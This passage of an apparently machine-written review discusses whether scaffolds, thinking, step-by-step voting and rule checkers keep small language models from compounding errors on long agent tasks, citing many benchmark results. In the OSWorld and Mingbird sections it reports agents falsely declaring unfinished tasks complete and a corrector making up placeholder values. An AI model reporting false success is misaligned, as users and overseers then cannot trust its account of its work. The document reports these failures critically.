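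Adding text to the context can also do harm. Qwen3-8B never lost count in the plain version of the task, but it lost count in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. Giving the model a list of the records it had already seen reduced its mistakes in flagging repeats but also made it lose count in every run. Scaffolds that keep adding notes and search results to a small model's context may cause similar trade-offs.

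The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. The team that ran the running-total experiment also read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a simulated household benchmark. They acknowledge that judging individual steps is subjective.

### How far thinking solves the problem

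With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning. Their accuracy on turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the scaffold deleted the reasoning from previous turns, so each turn depended less on the ones before it. Training that rewards correct answers may also have made the models less likely to continue whatever pattern is in the context.

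Thinking also let models do much more in a single turn. In a test of 2025 models that required 80% accuracy, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six dictionary values at once without thinking. With it, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. But when models were given ten words per turn and allowed to think, larger models could still complete more turns.

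Other remedies helped less. Asking Gemma 3 to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Asking it to recheck its total on every turn helped at first, but the extra text filled its context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it. Deleting older turns helped Gemma 3 12B considerably, but this works only when the latest few turns contain everything the model needs.

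Thinking protects models less when the context contains a whole mistaken argument instead of a wrong number. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed reasoning models an incorrect solution, told them to check it, and asked them to write a new solution. The table gives the models' accuracy on ten problems from the AIME 2024 contest.

| Model | No earlier attempt | One incorrect attempt in context |
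|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.3% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% |

The two Qwen3 models lost about the same amount despite differing in size. GPT-5's score barely changed here, though it fell almost six points on a similar set from AIME 2025. The comparison with GPT-5 is not quite even, because the researchers chose problems on which open models had mixed results, and GPT-5 already solved most of them.

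Telling the models that the earlier solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle, attempts made after seeing a wrong solution were closer to it in structure than attempts made from scratch were. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from round to round, while majority voting among separate attempts improved it. A scaffold for a small model may therefore work better if it discards failed attempts than if it prompts the model to learn from them.

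Deleting the model's reasoning can also be a mistake. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short fingerprint. The model had to make 196 dependent tool calls in the right order and copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. A model with 99% accuracy per step would succeed 14% of the time. On the more successful of two hosting services, 34 runs produced a fingerprint and 21 of those were exactly right, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per step.

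Another 71 runs on that service produced no fingerprint, because they looped or stopped early or because the researchers aborted them during development. Counting all of these as failures would lower the success rate to 20%. Success collapsed when the model's earlier reasoning was not kept in its context. In the running-total experiment, deleting earlier reasoning did no such harm, so whether to keep it seems to depend on the task and the model.

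The failures in this test also weren't random. In seven long runs, the model jumped from round 39 of the procedure straight to round 48, a mistake that a fixed error rate per step can't describe. gpt-oss-120b also isn't a small model as defined here, since it has about 117 billion parameters, though it uses only about 5.5 billion for each token. Its success shows that a long run is possible with little computation per step, but not that a model which fits on one consumer GPU could do the same.

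### A checkable answer does not make a long chain easy

Long reasoning problems with definite answers show how length affects model performance when checking is easy. *LongCoT*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, contains 2,500 problems in mathematics, chemistry, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem is short and has a verifiable answer, but solving it takes many interdependent steps and tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Leading models can handle each step on its own.

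When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.1%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores show how hard the benchmark was at release, not what current models can do. Gemini 3 Pro scores 91.7% on AIME 2026, a contest whose answers are also verifiable. The subjects differ, so length may not account for the whole gap, but a model can score low even when its individual steps are very accurate. With 99% accuracy per step, it would solve only about 10% of problems that need 230 steps.

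Researchers can also lengthen existing tests, as *R-Horizon* does by combining problems into interdependent sequences. Compounding errors alone would explain part of the drop in scores on these longer tests. A model that solves each problem 90% of the time should complete 59% of five-problem chains, and a lower score would mean that its accuracy per problem also falls as the chain goes on.

Making many attempts and checking only the final answer helps less and less as tasks get longer. A model with 99% accuracy per step and independent errors has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in one attempt. With a perfect check on the final answer, 100 attempts give it a 50% chance of completing 495 steps at least once, and 10,000 attempts raise that to 953 steps. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds only about 230 steps, and each longer attempt takes more compute. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the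 model would have the same 50% chance of completing 693 steps in a single attempt. A scaffold that can check the work partway can use less compute by repeating one bad step instead of the whole run.

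## Can decomposition and step-by-step checks stop errors from compounding?

To try to stop errors from compounding, a scaffold can take a vote among several answers at each step, or check the proposed action with a program, before the model starts the next step. These methods have produced very large gains for weak models on some long tasks, which is the best evidence against the sceptical view.

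### Voting on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a scaffold called MAKER that makes separate model calls for every step. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each call contains only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For each step, the scaffold does the following:

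1. It asks the model for the next move and the position that results from it.
2. It discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. Otherwise it counts the reply as one vote for that exact move and position.
4. It repeats this until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then accepts that answer and goes on to the next step.

Suppose the model gets a step right with probability p, and voting continues until one answer leads by k votes. In the worst case for voting, all the model's errors are the same wrong answer, and the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At 99% accuracy, each extra vote of lead makes an error about 99 times less likely. A lead of two votes gives a 99% chance of completing 100 steps, a lead of three does the same for 10,000 steps, and a lead of four for a million. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the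 task's length. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls on average, so at this accuracy a million-step task takes only about twice as many calls per step as a 100-step one.

The table compares voting with full reruns on a 200-step task. It assumes independent errors, one call per step, and a perfect check on the final answer for the reruns.

| Step accuracy | Method | Calls | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
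| 95% | One run | 200 | 0.004% |
| 95% | 32 whole runs | 6,400 | 0.1% |
| 95% | Voting on each step, k = 3 | about 670 | 97% |
| 99.9% | One run | 200 | 82% |
| 99.9% | Voting on each step, k = 2 | about 400 | 99.98% |

When a model gets each step right 95% of the time, voting on each step completes the task almost every time, with about a tenth of the calls needed to rerun the whole task 32 times. Rerunning the whole task would take about 20,000 runs, or four million calls, to reach even a 50% chance of success.

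Voting also lets the weaker model beat a single run of the stronger one. When both models use voting, both succeed nearly always and differ mainly in cost. The weaker model needs about 670 calls and the stronger one 400, so the weaker model is still cheaper if each of its calls costs a tenth as much.

The saving in computation depends on keeping the steps small. Two long sequences of moves rarely match exactly, so votes for any one sequence seldom accumulate. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, a model with 95% accuracy per step would use about 160 times as much computation if each call covered 100 steps instead of one.

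### A million moves without an error

Solving the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues ran MAKER on this puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model of undisclosed size, accepting each move once it led by three votes. It made every move correctly. At an error rate of one in 1,000 moves, a single run without voting would have almost no chance of finishing. Requiring a two-vote lead would succeed about 35% of the time, and requiring a three-vote lead would succeed about 99.9% of the time.

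gpt-oss-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, had the lowest projected cost of all the models they considered. The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini instead because the service hosting gpt-oss-20B was less reliable. No model known to be small has therefore completed the full run, although the projection suggests that one could.

The errors in this run were not completely independent. When the researchers allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than chance would predict. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. Discarding these long replies removed many of the shared errors.

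One step still took 18 votes. In two of the wrong replies, the model misread which end of a list was the top of a peg and chose the same illegal move. But the replies gave different resulting positions, so they counted as votes for different answers.

A short computer program can solve this puzzle without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether models can reliably carry out a known plan, which they distinguish from having the insight to make one.

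### Where voting breaks down

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same kind of voting to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two rows of coloured pieces by sliding and jumping them. The prompt again contained the strategy. With one step per call and a lead of three votes, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the 143-move version in 76% of runs but the 168-move version in only 16%. If the error rate per move had stayed constant, the 25 extra moves would have lowered its success rate only to about 72%.

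The model was nearly perfect on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. Its usual mistake was to leave out one piece when it wrote down a long row of identical red pieces. Voting makes the model less accurate on such steps, and even one of them can ruin the whole run. If the model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its accuracy to 23%, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further.

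The Towers of Hanoi avoids this problem because each disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might also reduce the errors, but they did not test this. Whether a vote works can therefore depend on how the designer writes down the state of the task.

Their own remedy gives the model slightly more context. When its votes on a step disagree, the model writes out eight steps at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and the scaffold takes a vote among the moves in these longer sequences. This can help because a step is sometimes easier when the model reaches it from an earlier one. GPT-5.2 got one difficult step right half the time when it started there, and every time when it started two steps earlier. With this method, o4-mini's success on the 168-move puzzle rose from 16% to 56%, and it solved the 195-move version in 76% of runs.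 The method used four to five times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

Different models had trouble with different steps, so a vote among several models might avoid some shared errors. Splitting a task into single steps is not always best, and the right amount of context varies with the model and the task.

Extra votes also add less when they tend to be right or wrong together. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula in which N votes with a correlation of ρ between each pair are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.2, ten votes are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and any number of votes is worth at most five.

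AI workers often fail on the same problems in at least one set of realistic coding tasks. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that on 23 of 55 tasks (42%), at least half of the 30 workers failed, so a majority vote would fail too. That vote would be on whole tasks, and voting on smaller steps might give better results.

Voting on programs is hard because correct programs, like correct proofs, rarely match exactly. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting among five samples added only 2 points on a set of short Python problems and 0.5 points on a function-calling test. The paper attributes these small gains to correct answers splitting the vote.

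In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a business product from the software company Lyzr that already uses this approach, splitting office work into small actions and running each one on several models. They calculate that five votes reduce a 5% error rate to 0.11%, and report 3.4 errors per million with up to 13 votes. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that each action has one correct output. When a model is wrong more than half the time on an action, they recommend splitting the action further or giving it to a more capable model, but the scaffold must first identify those actions.

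### Checking actions with a program

Voting can only compare a model's answers with each other, but if a designer can write down the rules of a task, a program can check the actions directly. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does this for household robots in simulation. A model reads an instruction and writes a plan using nine kinds of action, such as going to an object, grasping it or opening a container. GAVEL simulates the plan on a graph that records the rooms, objects and relations between them. If the plan has the robot take a potato from a closed fridge, for example, GAVEL adds a step to open the fridge first. It also adds steps to close containers and switch off appliances afterwards. When the rules do not determine a fix, GAVEL sends the model a description of the problem and prompts it for a new plan.

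The researchers tested four models on 100 instructions, each combining two to five chores.

| Model | Alone | With GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.6% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6% | 99.4% |

Qwen3-4B with GAVEL did almost twice as well as Claude Sonnet 5 alone. However, the models working alone had to write a whole plan at once, without finding out whether any action had worked, so their low scores are a poor guide to how they would do in an ordinary agent loop. When all the models used GAVEL, Qwen3-4B still failed on about a quarter of the instructions, while both large models failed on less than 1%.

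In a separate test on 100 single tasks, averaging about 12 actions each, having a program make the obvious repairs helped the small model Qwen3-4B more than explaining its mistakes and asking for a new plan. Alone, the model succeeded on 21.8% of tasks. Feedback and retries raised this to 55.4%, automatic repairs without a second attempt raised it to 67.7%, and the two together raised it to 88.8%.

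The language model was still needed for some instructions. A planner that used only the graph completed 60.2% of a larger set of 500 instructions. It failed on every one that required an appliance to wash, dry or cook something, because the graph did not record, for example, that washing a plate means running the dishwasher.

Blocking illegal actions can also help a great deal when they often cause failure. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) cites a public chess competition in which illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses. In the paper's experiments, Flash wrote programs to check moves and revised them whenever a game rejected a move they had allowed. After about 15 rounds of revision on average, the programs allowed only legal moves in tests on all 145 text games. With them, Flash won 56% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%,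 across 16 two-player games.

The same approach did not raise success in customer service. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, translated the company rules in τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, into the proof language Lean. Their program checks every tool call against these rules before the call runs. Across five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the program cut forbidden changes to customer records and other data from at least 33 to none, but average task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. Explaining why a call was blocked raised success to 70.9%, not significantly different from the 72.7% without the program.

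An illegal chess move can lose the game at once, so blocking it helps even if the replacement is only average. A customer-service agent still has to find the right action after the program blocks a wrong one. Even with explanations, the models met the missing requirement and then carried out the blocked action in only 9.1% of cases.

Sankar and colleagues also tested, after the runs had finished, whether a program could repair the blocked calls. For 88 of 252 calls with unsuitable arguments, it found a similar call that the rules allowed, but an allowed call is not necessarily what the customer wants. GAVEL's graph contains the goal as well as the rules, so its program can also test whether a repaired plan achieves the instructed goal.

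### Who did the hard part?

In each of these successes, someone or something other than the model had already done part of the work. For the Towers of Hanoi, the researchers wrote the strategy, defined a single step and chose a compact way to record the position. GAVEL's designers wrote the conditions and effects of all nine actions, supplied a map of the rooms, and trained two small models on 8,000 examples to extract the objects and goals from each instruction. The simulation left out physical problems such as whether the robot's arm could reach an object.

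*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested a server that gave models written business procedures one step at a time instead of all at once. For Ministral 3 8B, the share of tasks it answered correctly while following the procedure rose by 6.5 points. Part of that gain came from tasks it had already answered correctly while skipping most of the required tools. Counting all correct answers, the rise was only about 2.3 points. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points, and scores fell most on procedures with many branches because the models could not look ahead.

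The wording of the procedures mattered much more. In a related test, DeepSeek V3.2, a large open model, succeeded on 60.8% of tasks with the original procedures and 82.6% after they were rewritten to specify the exact tools, decision thresholds and exceptions. The success rate fell to 78.0% when the model received the rewritten procedures one step at a time. Writing procedures this precisely requires knowledge of the work.

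Some checks can be reused on many tasks without being redesigned. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a scaffold for models with one to nine billion parameters, which often report that a task is finished when the required files do not exist. The scaffold checks the working folder and rejects such a report until its checks pass. In a test on 18 new tasks, turning off most of these checks lowered the average score by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and Huang argue that at this size, the scaffold provides almost all of the process control that a large model would provide for itself. Checking that a file exists and opens properly does not, however, establish that its contents are right.

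Models can sometimes do the designer's work themselves. In *AutoHarness*, Flash wrote its own rule checkers, and in a further test it wrote complete programs to play 16 single-player games. Without any model calls during play, these programs scored an average of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with extended thinking. The games gave Flash immediate, reliable feedback on thousands of practice moves at no risk, which few tasks outside games and software offer. Flash may also be much larger than the small models considered here, as Google has not published its size.

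Meyerson and colleagues also let gpt-4.1-mini divide problems into steps itself. They asked it to multiply pairs of five-digit and six-digit numbers by repeatedly splitting each problem into two simpler ones and combining the results. The scaffold took votes on how to split the problem as well as on the answers. With enough votes, it solved all of the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Multiplication is a favourable case, though, because the methods for splitting it up are well known and each product has one correct value.

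The designer's contribution matters less when many people can reuse it. Once someone has written a good procedure or checker, anyone can run it with a small model, and a person with a detailed plan for harmful work could use a small model in the same way. If nobody has broken a task into steps, the small model has to plan it itself or get help from a person or a stronger model.

### What happens on open-ended work

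Dividing a task into clear steps is not enough when the steps are hard. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives coding agents 69 software tasks, each already divided into steps that build on the agent's earlier code. Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model, passed every step in 17.8% of its runs, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 10.1%.

Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Part of this gap is probably because difficult tasks contain several difficult steps, but faulty code from one step can also make the next one harder. Even an agent that passed each step 70% of the time would complete only 17% of five-step tasks. Agents did better on tasks about making programs faster, where Fable 5.1 completed 45.8%. No model completed more than 8.8% of the tasks that required building a system and then changing it release by release.

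Voting on later steps can also fail when an earlier step is wrong. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides a sales-tax decision into five parts, beginning with what kind of product or service is being sold. If the model gets this wrong, its decisions about jurisdiction, tax rate and exemptions may all be based on that mistake. Extra votes on the tax rate would then probably agree on the rate for the wrong product.

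A scaffold for building software would have to catch similar mistakes in code. Two different programs can do the same job, so the scaffold would need to run tests instead of checking for an exact match. Those tests would have to cover the behaviour that later steps depend on, including features that the agent has not built yet.

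## What does scaffolding add when a small model must use tools over many steps?

The scaffolds that best kept errors from compounding relied on people to divide the task into steps or write down its rules beforehand. An agent working in ordinary software usually has neither kind of help. It has to choose a tool, read the result, remember what matters and decide when the job is done. Several 2026 studies tested small models on this kind of work, keeping the weights fixed and varying only the scaffold or the amount of computation.

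### One small model in three roles

AppWorld is a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks across nine simulated apps. The agent writes short programs that call the apps' 457 commands, and must log in, look things up and carry information from one app to another. In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on 168 of these tasks, using a single GPU with 24 GB of memory.

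On its own, the model completed 5.4% of the tasks. In many of its failures, it called a command without reading the documentation, got the argument names wrong, and then guessed at other names. The failed calls filled its context until it lost the access token it had received at login, so it started logging in again.

The scaffold uses the same model as a summariser, a main agent and a corrector. The summariser shortens the history once it passes about 6,000 tokens, but copies access tokens and app outputs word for word. The main agent writes the next program from the shortened history. The corrector checks that program against the documentation and the latest error message before the program runs. The corrector isn't given the history, so the agent's mistaken assumptions in it can't influence the corrector's output.

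The model completed 15 tasks (8.9%) with this scaffold and 9 without it. All six extra tasks were at the easiest of three difficulty levels, where the success rate rose from 15.8% to 26.3%. The model completed no tasks at the two harder levels, with or without the scaffold. A compressed version of the model, which left room for a longer context, improved from 3.0% to 5.9%.

The increase from 5.4% to 8.9% is large in relative terms, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so its true size is uncertain. Even 8.9% is still low compared with the 48.8% that GPT-4o, a large model from 2024, scored in the benchmark's original evaluation.

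Other details of the set-up may matter more than this scaffold. McClendon and colleagues cite another group's result for Qwen3-8B, which averaged 15.0% over four attempts per task without that group's memory system. They attribute the difference from their own 5.4% to the repeated attempts. But extra attempts raise the chance of at least one success, not the average, so something else, such as context length or how answers were sampled, probably explains most of the difference.

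The gains were concentrated on easy tasks, which is consistent with the results for little-coder, a coding scaffold for small models that helped on short programming exercises. An agent can finish a short exercise before its history grows long enough to cause problems, so success there is weak evidence that scaffolding helps with work that depends on remembering many earlier steps.

The AppWorld scaffold also changed the reasons for failure. GPT-4o assigned each failed run of the compressed model to one main cause.

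| Main cause of failure | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Login details | 46 | 43 |
| Reasoning or planning | 43 | 54 |
| Wrong arguments in a call | 29 | 15 |
| Missing call or wrong command name | 13 | 17 |
| Loop | 3 | 2 |
| Everything else | 29 | 27 |
| All failed runs | 163 | 158 |

Failures caused by wrong arguments fell by 14, but failures of reasoning or planning rose by 11, and the total fell by only five. McClendon and colleagues suggest that the simpler errors had hidden the model's weak planning.

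A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of runs avoid malformed calls, and 10% of those runs also have a sound plan. The success rate is then 6%. If a scaffold removes every malformed call, the success rate rises only to 10%, and the share of runs that fail because of a bad plan rises from 54% to 90%. The model plans no worse than before, but more of its runs now last long enough to fail because of a bad plan.

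The corrector also introduced errors. Programs for the hardest tasks often needed access tokens or user IDs from earlier steps. Because the corrector couldn't see the history, it sometimes made up placeholder values.

### More history helps, but more steps hardly do

Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, tested four models of 7 to 30 billion parameters on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real desktop programs. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and chooses an action, such as clicking or typing.

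Showing the agents one earlier screenshot raised their average success rate from about 18% to over 25%. Success peaked at 28.6% with four earlier screenshots and was 27.2% with eight, a difference small enough to be noise. Without any history, one agent kept clicking the same menu items because it had no record of its earlier clicks, but it completed the task when given four screenshots.

Raising the step limit from 15 to 100 made little difference to most of the models. The Qwen models improved somewhat between 15 and 50 steps and hardly at all after that. Fewer runs ran out of steps, but more ended in false success, where the agent declares an unfinished task complete. That can be worse for the user, who will notice a stalled run but may miss a false report of success.

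A higher step limit doesn't help an agent that has already stopped. More steps did help Gemma 3 12B slightly in Shen and colleagues' experiment, possibly because their scaffold told the agent to reconsider whenever it signaled that it had finished. Both results suggest that a small agent needs help deciding when to stop, as well as enough steps to continue.

Lee and Choi also divided the work between two models. A Qwen model planned the next action from the screen, and a 7B model turned the plan into exact screen coordinates. Other developers had reported gains from this arrangement when a large proprietary model did the planning. With the small planners, the success rate was lower than a single agent's at every history length, and token use was higher.

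Some failures came from the handover. In one run, the planner left out a required description of the screen and wrote its action as ordinary text instead of code, so the scaffold could not read it. Performance partly recovered when the planner wrote four candidate plans, since usually at least one was readable and the system could choose the best. The two-model system still did worse than the single agent and cost much more to run. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the work, because the two-model system used a different model to locate things on the screen.

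### Can small agents beat large ones that have the same tools?

In the GAIA results described earlier, a 4B model with tools beat a 32B model without them. That shows the value of tools, but large models can use tools too. The current version of that study, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compares small and large models when both have tools. The table shows the scores of Qwen3 models on the same 165 GAIA questions.

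| Set-up | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, no thinking | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Thinking only | 8.5% | 11.5% |
| Tools only | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tools and thinking | 21.8% | 23.0% |
| Orchestrator with sub-agents, thinking in the orchestrator | 23.0% | – |

With tools and thinking, the 8B model answered two fewer questions correctly than the 32B model. In the last row, the small model's work is divided among an orchestrator, which plans, and three sub-agents, which search the web, run code and read files. This raised its score by two questions, tying it with the 32B model. Most of the improvement therefore came from tools and thinking, and very little from dividing the work.

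*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* claims in its conference abstract that small systems "consistently outperform" much larger single agents, even those with tools. The full results do not support "consistently". With thinking enabled in the orchestrator, the 8B system tied on GAIA, trailed slightly on three other benchmarks, and won clearly only on AIME, by 55% to 45%. The orchestrator made no tool calls on AIME, so that win is not evidence about using tools.

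The narrow gap on GAIA is still evidence against the claim that tools always favour large models. In the study's earlier version, tools had widened the gap between a 4B and a 32B model. This comparison uses a larger small model, and much of the narrowing came from thinking. Both models still failed more than three-quarters of the questions.

GAIA is also a weak test of long tasks. With thinking turned off, the 8B system made 447 tool calls across the 165 questions, an average of fewer than three per question. A model can do well on such questions and still lose track of a task that takes fifty calls.

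Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator's capacity matters more than that of the sub-agents. With thinking enabled, the 8B orchestrator scored 23.0% with 1.7B sub-agents and 23.6% with 32B sub-agents. Without thinking, it scored 7.9% and 13.3%, respectively. Good planning largely made up for weak sub-agents, which supports Belcak and colleagues' argument that small models can handle the narrow calls inside an agent.

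But the results are stronger evidence that the orchestrator needs to think than that it needs to be large. When every model in the system could think, a 32B orchestrator scored between 21.2% and 23.6%, depending on its helpers, while an 8B orchestrator with 8B helpers scored 24.8%. The differences amount to only a few questions, so they don't show that the smaller orchestrator is better, but the larger one had no visible advantage.

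Thinking in the orchestrator also reduced the average number of turns from 3.6 to 2.0, so it added only 0.6 seconds per question, compared with about six seconds for thinking in the sub-agents. A scaffold for a small model can save a lot of computation by having the orchestrator think before it assigns work and by keeping that work simple.

In *ToolOrchestra*, researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong trained an 8B model to manage other models and tools, and it scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5. This result does not show what scaffolding adds to a small model alone, because the training changed the small model's weights and the models it managed did some of the work.

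### When speed makes up for size

The GAIA comparisons allow a slower model to take longer. When a task has a deadline, a small model's speed can let it take more steps. The number of steps an agent can take is roughly the time limit divided by the time per step, which includes both the model's response time and the tool's.

Suppose a small model responds in one second, a large one in four, and the time limit is 1,000 seconds. With instant tools, the small model gets 1,000 steps and the large one 250. If each tool call takes 50 seconds, the small model gets 19 steps and the large one 18, so the small model's speed gives it almost no advantage.

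*Timely Machine* found this pattern in four text adventure games. The 8B model's win with instant tools, described earlier, was in only one game, though the 32B model had no clear advantage in the other three. When each action took about 50 seconds, the 32B model did best in all four. The smallest models trailed at every tool speed.

The researchers had first fine-tuned all the models on the same examples of play, so none was the ordinary released version. They also ran them all on the same data-centre GPUs. The difference in speed could be greater on a home computer that can barely hold the larger model.

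More time helped in the games, where the agent learns by exploring. It made little difference when the agent had to write and run machine-learning programs, because the first few versions of the code usually determined the final result. A small model whose first versions are poor therefore gains little from more time. On one of these programming tasks, classifying leaves, the 8B model's programs averaged 32.0% accuracy and the 32B model's 51.8%.

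Further training changed the result much more. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers within a time limit, an 8B model's programs reached 93.9% on the leaf task. Adding a scaffold without this training is unlikely to bring the same improvement.

### More votes at each step can make a web agent worse

Voting on every step worked very well for the Towers of Hanoi. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on websites. At each step, their agent sampled up to 20 possible actions, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took an action from the largest group. Their model, gpt-oss-120b, is not small, so the results apply only indirectly to small models.

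| Actions sampled per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

On WebArena-Lite, whose tasks take roughly 8 to 12 steps, voting helped a little and then stopped helping. On Online-Mind2Web, where runs averaged 17.4 steps, voting lowered the success rate by a third while using about 21 times as many tokens. The researchers ran each Online-Mind2Web setting only once, but the score fell each time they increased the number of votes.

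They suspect that similar actions with different wording split the vote, even after their attempt to group them. The task probably makes this worse. In the Towers of Hanoi, the strategy gives one correct move at each step, but an agent on a shopping site might reach a product through the search box, a menu or a link. Votes for sensible actions can then split among these routes while a bad action wins.

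Using an arbiter helped more than voting. The arbiter is another call to the same model, which is given the page and the proposed actions and picks one. With five proposals per step, it raised success on Online-Mind2Web to 27.4%, compared with 20.2% for voting. But it also overruled good decisions. In one run, the agent had to find meat substitutes in an online grocery shop. Nine of ten proposals were to scroll down, which would have revealed the right category, but the arbiter chose to click on "Pantry Staples" and the task failed.

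Runs in which the arbiter overruled a strong majority at least once succeeded 35.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for other runs. The difference may partly reflect harder tasks, but it led the researchers to change the scaffold so that it accepts the vote when the proposals mostly agree and calls the arbiter only when they don't.

This raised success to 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web. These are the best results from several settings of the rule, and the average WebArena-Lite score across all settings was 45.6%. Scaffolding can improve an agent on tasks of this length, but the gain depends on spending extra computation at the uncertain steps. At about 42% of steps, more than nine in ten proposals already agreed, and further votes could add little.

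### How runs fail, and what software can repair

A scaffold can correct a mistake only if it can detect it, and completing the task also requires a way to determine the right action. The examples below, mostly from runs by Qwen models, show how much a scaffold's ability to do both varies with the kind of failure.

**Malformed tool calls.** The OSWorld planner wrote its action as ordinary text, an error software can detect at once. The scaffold can then ask again or use another candidate. Wrong argument names are also easy to detect when the scaffold has the documentation, and in AppWorld the corrector roughly halved the failures they caused. But a format check won't catch a correctly written call that does the wrong thing, such as sending the right message to the wrong person.

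**Loops.** In one GAIA run, Żywot and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B what a character says in an online video. The model called a nonexistent tool, "video_analysis", 15 times until it ran out of turns. A scaffold can easily reject unknown tools or stop an agent that repeats a failed call, but the agent still needs another way to find the answer. With thinking turned on, the same model identified the tool as missing and found the line with one web search. On OSWorld, screenshots of earlier steps reduced loops and stalls, but false successes replaced many of them.

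**Lost information and forgotten constraints.** Qwen3-8B loses access tokens in AppWorld, but software can save a token outside the model's context and supply it whenever a program needs it. It can be harder to keep a model following an instruction, because the model may ignore it even while it is still in the context. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that had to buy a new product. The agent correctly set the filter to "new", but after a long series of pages it put a "renewed" item in the basket.

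A scaffold could check the item's condition before every purchase, but somebody would first have to turn the user's request into a rule. Even then, the rule can block a wrong purchase without helping the agent find the right product. Similarly, in the study by Sankar and colleagues, a program that checked customer-service actions stopped forbidden changes but didn't raise the success rate.

**Poor plans.** One GAIA question came with a file listing the revenue and rent of shops in a mall. Qwen3-8B had to find the shop with the lowest ratio of revenue to rent and report its type. With thinking turned off, it opened the file twice, never worked out that it should divide revenue by rent, and returned no answer. With thinking turned on, it planned the calculation first and got the answer right.

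More thinking can repair some plans, but it can also cause new failures. On another question, the model concluded that an online document was inaccessible and stopped without searching for it. In other cases, it reasoned through a calculation instead of running a program, and got it wrong. Ordinary software can rarely check whether a plan is good unless a designer has described the task's rules and goal, as GAVEL's designers did for household robots.

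Żywot and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B to name, in two words, the type of model that two sets of customer retention studies had in common. The agent made one general search, took the first plausible term it found, and answered "discrete time". The correct answer was "beta geometric". A scaffold would have detected no error, because the tool worked and the answer had the right form.

A scaffold can keep an agent from finishing until a file exists or a test passes. A research question usually has no such test, and a scaffold that only prompts the agent to continue may produce a longer run with the same wrong answer. Checkable tasks therefore have an advantage over equally long tasks without a check.

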